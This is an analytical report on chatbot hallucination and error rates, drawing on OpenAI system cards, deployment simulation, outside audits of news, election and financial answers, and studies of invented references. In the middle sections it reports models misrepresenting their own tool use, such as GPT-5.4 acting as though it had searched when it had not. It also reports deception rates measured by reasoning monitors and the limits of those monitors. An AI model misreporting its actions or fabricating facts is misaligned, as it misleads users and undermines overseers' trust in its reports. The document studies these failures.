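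These figures are the closest OpenAI published to an everyday error rate for these models, but they don't measure it exactly. OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models before release, so users never received the graded answers. The grader also makes mistakes, and it's unclear how OpenAI chose the prompts. Six to eight correct claims per answer is a lot for a product whose most common uses, according to the same card, include writing and coding. A reply that polishes an email, for example, contains almost no claims to check. If OpenAI left such conversations out, the error rate across all ChatGPT answers would be lower than the table suggests.

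### One model, two error rates

OpenAI repeated the test in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The news site Aigazine reported the values from the card:

| Model | Answers with a major error | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 1.5% |
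| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), supports these numbers. It reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were "without errors" when the model could search, which leaves the same 8.8%. The match suggests that "without errors" means without a major error, so an answer with a minor mistake could still count as error-free. For GPT-5.2, the announcement implies 6.1%, slightly more than the 5.8% that Aigazine reported. OpenAI ran the models at maximum reasoning effort for the announcement, which may explain the difference.

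Errors were more common without search. The announcement implies that 12.7% of GPT-5.1's answers and 12.0% of GPT-5.2's contained an error. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), quotes Mashable's figures from OpenAI's documentation: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. Both sources give the same figure for GPT-5.1, so Mashable's percentages are probably also shares of answers. If so, search cut GPT-5 Thinking's error rate by more than half, from 16.8% to 7.3%.

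GPT-5 Thinking (called gpt-5-thinking in the first card) made a major error in 4.8% of its answers in August and 7.3% in December, while the share of its claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. OpenAI's only explanation is a general note that it tests the latest versions of older models, so values may differ slightly from those published at launch. An update could have changed the model's error rate, but it would be strange for an update to raise one measure by half and cut the other by three quarters. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the grader or what it counts as an error.

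In August, the model made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, most of them probably minor. If its answers still contained about 7.5 claims each in December, an error rate of 1.1% would mean only about eight wrong claims per 100 answers, barely enough for one in each of the seven answers with a major error. Either nearly every error that OpenAI counted in December was major, or the grader was dividing answers into many more claims. OpenAI's description of the grader no longer mentions minor errors, which fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

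The fall from o3's 22.0% to GPT-5.2's 5.8% isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the two figures come from different versions of the test. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, though they also depend on the baseline. OpenAI announced that answers with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, and the reduction from GPT-5 was about a fifth.

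OpenAI also reports that, with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. This is almost certainly the share of claims that were wrong, since the overall figure for claims was 0.8%. That is compatible with GPT-5.2's overall rate of major errors, which was one answer in 17.

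### Conversations that users flagged

In spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* described a different kind of test, which used real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI chose these conversations to focus on cases where errors harm users, and it warns that they are especially prone to hallucination and don't represent ordinary traffic. Error rates on them will therefore be higher than in everyday use.

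The change probably has a technical reason as well. When fewer than 1% of claims are wrong, a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors. Harder prompts produce more errors, which makes it easier to tell two models apart.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure would mean that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, so OpenAI may mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. OpenAI explains the gap between the two figures by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims. For example, if GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 lowered that chance to 3.85% but made 13 claims per answer, the share would still be about 40%. Users would get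 more correct information from GPT-5.5, but about as many of its answers would contain an error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the faster model that ChatGPT uses for quick replies. OpenAI tested it on flagged conversations, on prompts representing ChatGPT conversations with a lot of factual content, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, especially on the medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI counted answers with any factual error, whereas the 2025 tests counted only answers with a major one. OpenAI says the results don't show how common errors are in production or what the average user experiences.

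OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the share of answers in flagged conversations that contain any error, and how often a model repeats the particular error that the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

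The second result is easier to achieve than the first, though it sounds more impressive, because a model can avoid the reported error and make a different one. The way conversations are selected for the test can also favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 5% of prompts wrong, but on unrelated prompts, and each repeats a given mistake half the time when it answers the same prompt again. On prompts that users flagged after a wrong answer from the first model, that model would be wrong about 50% of the time and the second about 5%, although the two are equally accurate overall. The real effect must be smaller, because both models tend to get difficult questions wrong. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models the flagged conversations came from, so it's hard to tell how much this helped GPT-5.6 against GPT-5.5.

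Flagged conversations also contain only errors that somebody noticed. A user who asks about an unfamiliar medicine and gets a plausible but wrong dose may never find out. A model could therefore make far fewer of the errors that users catch while still making nearly as many of those they miss.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary conversations before releasing it. The company calls it deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

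1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader label each reply for a fixed list of known problems. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast for that problem.
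5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The paper covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were divided equally between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the Thinking version of these models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding product Codex and software that connects to the models directly. They also left out conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover how well a model summarises an uploaded document.

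The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the result of a web search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of ten or more. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

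When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on the statistical test that the researchers had registered in advance. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which made the assumption hard to beat.

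To find the source of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance, but some simulated rates were far off. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulated and the real ChatGPT, not from users asking the new model different things. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed this. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, since OpenAI can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

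According to OpenAI, this method can't detect problems that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. This limit matters little for hallucinations, which are far more common.

### Why the rate of "fabricated facts" is so low

One of the 20 categories is "fabricated facts". The grader found these in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and 267.7 from GPT-5.2, or about 0.3% for each model. The December test had found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers, more than 20 times the rate of fabricated facts in its replies here.

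Most of the gap probably comes from the definition. A reply counts as containing fabricated facts only if it presents something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours. If the reasoning shows that the model has no information about the hours and the reply gives some anyway, the grader should flag it. If the reasoning contains the wrong hours with no sign of doubt, the reply is just as wrong, but the grader shouldn't flag it. This grader checks whether the reply conflicts with the reasoning, whereas the grader in the December test compared the reply with evidence on the web.

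The two tests also use different samples. The simulation draws evenly from all eligible messages, including requests for poems and messages containing only a thank-you. The December prompts may have contained more factual questions.

A related category, "conceals uncertainty", covers replies that present uncertain or incomplete information as certain. GPT-5.2's rate was 244 per 100,000. The two categories together cover at most about 0.5% of replies. If the samples were otherwise alike, that is less than a tenth of the share of answers in which the December test found a major error. So most hallucinations are probably mistakes that don't show in the model's reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss them.

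The forecast for fabricated facts was also poor. The simulation predicted 127.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, well under half the real rate. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 as the forecast would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues had at first recorded that rate as 74 because of a transcription error, which made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected the figure after seeing the results.

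The grader's labels are doubtful too. When the simulation for GPT-5.5 pointed to an increase in fabricated facts, OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that the grader for this category is less precise than those for other categories. OpenAI also couldn't fairly carry out the fifth step for GPT-5.5, which is to check the forecasts against what happened after release, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

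In December 2025, OpenAI had reported a broader figure, with GPT-5.2 Thinking deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This covered invented facts and citations, overconfident answers and false statements about tools or work done. OpenAI ran monitors over the models' reasoning in conversations from a trial before the full release. In the later paper, GPT-5.2's rates for all eight kinds of deceptive or evasive behaviour add up to less than 1% of replies. The two figures come from different traffic and probably use different definitions, as with the two error rates for GPT-5.

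Deployment simulation could in principle also measure ordinary hallucinations, and OpenAI says the method works for any property of a model's replies. It would need a grader that checks facts on the web, as in the 2025 tests. With that grader and the random sample of messages, it would come much closer to the rate of hallucinations in everyday use than flagged conversations do.

### A version for outsiders

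Researchers outside OpenAI can replay only public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these chats and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The rates of problems in these replies differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations that used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat simulations also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given problem 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is fairly weak for ranking models, but better than might be expected from two- or three-year-old chats.

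In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 0.1% could correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. The forecasts were much worse for six categories, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, that the researchers associate with agents and tools. WildChat contains little use of agents or tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

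Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar problems rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A test of ordinary factual errors wouldn't need the reasoning, because a grader can check the reply itself against the web.

An outside group could therefore have models from several companies answer the same WildChat prompts and then check the answers for factual errors. Sheahan and Carroll did part of this with 15 models from four companies and 10,000 prompts. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any behaviour it classed as misaligned, and didn't report factual errors separately. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could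 have the same bias.

Nobody has yet shown that WildChat predicts ordinary factual errors, since OpenAI's comparison didn't include them. WildChat's questions may also be unusual, because people who know their chats will be published probably avoid asking about their health or finances. A fact-checked WildChat test would still let researchers compare different companies' models on questions that real people asked.

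### Public chats checked by hand

The other main evidence from real use is AuthenHallu, a dataset of 400 hand-labelled conversations. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 40.8% of them. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 and involved 25 models. Even the latest predate GPT-5 by two years, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

The researchers chose the 400 conversations from a public collection of one million, and how they chose them affects the rate. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed those with very short or very long questions, toxic content or blanked-out names. They grouped the remaining conversations, about 48,000, by topic and dropped the groups that were mainly story writing or programming, because such answers are hard to judge objectively. They then picked the most typical conversations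 on each topic from the roughly 25,600 left.

Dropping stories and code makes sense for a study of hallucinations, but it removed almost half of the remaining conversations. If none of the removed conversations contained a hallucination, the rate for all 48,000 would be about 22% instead of 41%. The true figure is probably in between, since code can also contain hallucinations, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

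Of the 251 answers with a hallucination, 157 contradicted known facts, which is 19.6% of all 800 answers. The hallucination rate was 60% for questions about dates and the calendar, as high as for mathematics, and 42% for questions about AI models. A current chatbot that can look up the date, run a calculation or search the web should do considerably better on these questions.

The 19.6% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers in which OpenAI found a major error two years later, but this doesn't mean that models had stopped improving. The 2023 answers averaged only about 100 words, which gave the models fewer chances to go wrong. Ren and colleagues also relied on human readers, who tend to overlook errors, and a single person labelled half of the conversations. OpenAI's grader could search the web for every claim, and would probably have found more errors in the 2023 answers than the human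 readers did.

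## What do outside tests on news, voting and public advice find?

Outsiders can't see most conversations with chatbots, but they can put their own questions to the same products and check the answers. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and election groups have done this repeatedly since 2025. Their tests cover products from several companies, which OpenAI's measurements don't, and concentrate on subjects where a wrong answer can do harm. The headline failure rates range from 0% to 90%, largely because the testers counted very different things as failures.

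### News

The best-known news test comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

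EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, so the 45% is not the share of answers with false facts. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would be about 34%. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

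The wording of the test may have added to the sourcing problems. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and ordinary users rarely ask for that. For example, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article about Yle.

That answer also named Pope Francis, who had died the month before. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. These products could search the web, so they weren't limited to the information in their training data.

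Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. With only 30 questions, a different choice of news stories could have moved the overall rate by several percentage points.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-rated answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. There were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so the smaller drop could be due to chance. The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the full test in 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in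 July.

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots were getting worse. Its analysts regularly ask ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time, and a year later 35% of the time. Over the same year they stopped declining to answer, as NewsGuard found and the EBU also noted:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
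|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

So the chatbots gave more wrong answers and more right ones. If they had answered every question in 2025 but kept their 2024 error rate per answer, they would have been wrong 26% of the time. By that estimate, about half of the 17-point rise came from answering more questions.

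The true share could be higher, because the chatbots had probably been declining the harder questions. If they did exactly as well as before on the 69% of questions they would have answered in 2024, they got 17 wrong and 14 right out of the other 31 in every 100. That 55% failure rate is plausible for questions that a cautious chatbot avoids, so the whole rise could have come from answering more. We can't tell from NewsGuard's totals whether it did.

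A smaller test in July 2026 gave a better result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false report to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NewsGuard's earlier audits used different stories, chatbots and scoring, so the failure rate of about 25% isn't evidence of a fall from 35%.

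NPR also cites a paper on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. About one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources, mostly because they had no citation. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a study for the *New York Times* in which 37% to 56% of Overviews were unsupported. The results may well agree, since the first counts claims and the second counts whole Overviews. If one claim in nine is unsupported, independently of the others, 38% of Overviews with four claims and 56% of those with seven will contain at least one unsupported claim.

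Forum AI's NewsBench, launched in May 2026, covers both ordinary and contested news questions. Its 3,136 prompts are about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

Many of the errors were small, such as a share price a few dollars off or a market date wrong by a day, but some were large. Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI's more widely quoted figure of 90% for election answers also counts partisan slant and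 poor sources. The chatbots also found breaking news particularly difficult, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

AI judges marked the answers. Forum AI adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of former officials, economists and journalists 86% of the time. If that figure applied to factual errors across the whole test, the true error rate could be as low as 16% (if all disagreements were false alarms) or as high as 44% (if all were missed errors). ChatGPT's 9% error rate suggests that false alarms were less common than the 16% figure assumes, at least on its answers.

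### Voting before the 2026 midterms

Voting is a hard subject for chatbots because the rules differ between states and change between elections, while old pages stay online. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes the 151,872 answers. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races.

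In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the average for the other four was about 7%. The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, made an error or gave no answer in 32% of the Spanish responses about voting, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner presents all these results as interim, with a final report due in early November.

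The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, got a similar overall rate with a different method. Its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states. Seven analysts compared the models' answers with correct answers compiled beforehand from official sources.

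In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the average share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%.

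De la Fuente and colleagues single out that 12% of answers, which contained false or outdated information, as potentially harmful. But they define an incomplete answer as one that leaves out a required step and could therefore lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the relevant figure for a voter may be closer to 29%. The researchers chose states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were before the courts, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the country.

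At the low end, States United, a group that works on US elections, found no factual errors in 402 answers it collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews in January and February 2026. In the 497 answers it collected in autumn 2025, it had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of AI Overviews'.

The improvement is probably real, but the 0% error rate overstates Google's accuracy. In February, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which gives no deadline that could be wrong. All 79 answers that States United collected through one of its test accounts were lists like this. Incomplete answers also didn't count as errors, although ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The second round also covered three states instead of six.

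In October the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports a "48-percent error rate", but this is mostly a count of missing answers. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, which is about 11 wrong districts in every 100 attempts. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri voter also included a Senate race that wasn't taking place.

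### Public services and money

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how steady chatbots' answers are. It asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims that circulate on the more sensitive topics. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

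The answer to a question could change from one day to the next, though Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. This inconsistency still matters for audits that ask each question once, as de la Fuente and colleagues did. The average over hundreds of questions will be about right, but a single check will usually miss an error that a chatbot makes one day in ten.

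The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, built a much larger test called CitizenQuery-UK, with more than 22,000 computer-generated questions of the kind people ask about government services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit. The correct answers come from the government's website, gov.uk. The institute found that the models were generally accurate but occasionally badly wrong. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman described a maternity grant as available in Scotland, where it isn't.

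Both are small open models that few people would use as their everyday chatbot, and so is gpt-oss-20b, the source of the institute's other main example. The test also included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but the institute's announcement gives no error rate for any model. The researchers also found that models became less accurate when made to answer more briefly.

The highest overall failure rate comes from a study by Saturn, a British firm that sells AI tools to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each. The questions covered mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time.

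Most of those failures were omissions. In 18.4% of them, the answer left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and in 37.1% it was incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. Even if every failure that wasn't an omission involved a false statement, at most about 25% of all answers contained one. The result depends largely on what Saturn decided an answer must include, since a correct explanation of inheritance tax would fail if it left out one required deadline. Saturn also has an interest in showing that consumers need advisers.

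### Why the rates are higher than in real conversations

In its own test on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers. Most of the outside figures are far above that, and broad definitions of failure are one reason. The gap shrinks a good deal when only false or outdated statements count:

| Test | Headline figure | False or outdated statements |
|---|---|---|
| News, 22 broadcasters | 45% | 20% |
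| NewsBench, election questions | 90% | 36% |
| Voting rules in ten states, English | 29% | 12% |
| Congressional districts in voter guides | 48% | about 11% |
| Financial questions | 57% | at most about 25% |

The age of the models explains much of the remaining difference in the broadcasters' results. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it. In August 2025, OpenAI's own test found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers, which is within the 18% to 22% range that the journalists found for the four products. The match is partly luck, because the questions and the marking were different, but it gives no reason to think that the journalists were much harsher than OpenAI.

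OpenAI's figures also cover only ChatGPT, which did better than most of its competitors in the 2026 audits. NewsBench found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, Gardner found them in about 10% of its answers on voting logistics, and de la Fuente and colleagues faulted 11% of GPT-5.5's answers, counting incomplete ones. These rates are fairly close to OpenAI's own. Much of the gap between the audits' averages and OpenAI's rates comes from other companies' chatbots, for which there are no comparable figures from real conversations.

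However, models sold under the same brand name can perform very differently. In Saturn's study, the best model was Claude Opus 5, a paid model, which failed 39% of the time. The worst free model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 82% of the time. Overall, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The results of an audit of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" therefore depend on which version the testers used, and most people use the free versions.

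Companies often object that testers used the wrong version of a model or accessed it the wrong way. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked models about viral claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Google replied that the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, and some models had by then switched to correct answers that cited Full Fact's new articles, so later correct answers don't show what users would have seen at the time of the trial. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images or videos in them. This objection is fair for the many errors that involved fake pictures. Full Fact also didn't report how many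 answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate.

Error rates also depend on the questions, though loaded questions aren't always harder. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked five loaded questions per state, on familiar subjects such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voting machines. No model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time, so the models did better on these than on plain questions about procedure. The chatbots NPR tested, however, failed about a quarter of the time on false stories that were at most seven months old. A likely reason for the difference is that fact-checkers have written a great deal about the older claims. One researcher told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

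New propaganda and changing election rules are also a small part of what people ask about. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. Google called the questions in NPR's test "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is probably true, but a chatbot's accuracy on other topics doesn't help a voter who asks about a registration deadline.

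### Do chatbot users end up misinformed?

Audits count errors in chatbots' answers, but they don't measure what people believe after reading those answers. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports randomised trials that measured this directly with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants first rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

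Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four topics, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive. Many voters already use chatbots this way. In a separate survey around the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one for information relevant to their vote.

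NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, and the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. A page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, which if anything favored search. The AI summaries above the results did worse than the links, and Google's and Microsoft's summaries differed widely.

These results are consistent with the audits. A chatbot can get a date or a percentage wrong and still leave its user better informed about whether vaccines are safe. Search results contain errors too, and an audit that tests only chatbots can't show whether people would have been better informed without chatbots. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots don't leave voters generally less informed than search does.

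The AISI study is weaker evidence on the harms that the voting and benefits tests looked for. Its four topics are major public issues with plenty of reliable material online, and AISI tested a handful of models in short sessions during one election in one country. It measured average changes in belief about claims chosen in advance. Someone who learned a lot about immigration policy but was given the wrong registration deadline would count as better informed in such a test, and could still miss the chance to vote.

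## How often do models invent citations, and how many reach courts and journals?

Invented references are the easiest hallucinations to verify, because a book or court ruling either exists or doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a chatbot's account of inheritance tax is complete. Researchers can also look for invented references in millions of documents. A reference to a real paper can still list the wrong authors, or cite the paper for a claim it doesn't contain, which was the more common error in HalluHard once models could search.

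### References from memory

Early chatbots often invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still quotes these figures. Chelli and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on references for medical reviews. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that only 16% to 20% of the DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) were correct.

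In November 2025, Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University published a similar test of GPT-4o, using six literature reviews on mental health. Of 176 references, GPT-4o invented 35, or 19.9%. Another 64 cited real papers but had errors such as a wrong date or page number. Tech.co covered the study under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time", which is wrong because the two groups only reach 56% if real papers cited with errors are counted as fabrications.

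Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. They searched four indexes for the title of each reference the models gave and reviewed near matches by hand. They counted a reference as invented if no index had its title.

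Across all 26 models, 55% of responses were invented references, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it did give were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%, so its references were more likely to exist.

GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76% of responses, so its rate of invention was at most 24%. It was at least 13%, the lowest rate for any model that rarely declined. Only 48% of its responses also had the right journal, year and authors. Most models made more mistakes with authors than with other details. Among all the references with a real title and identifier, 97% had the right journal but only 52% had the right authors. When the author list was wrong, the model had typically named the first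 author correctly and made up the others.

GPT-5.5 did better when it could choose what to cite. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. Their software found a close match for 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. At high effort, another 8.5% had a possible match and 6.8% had no acceptable match.

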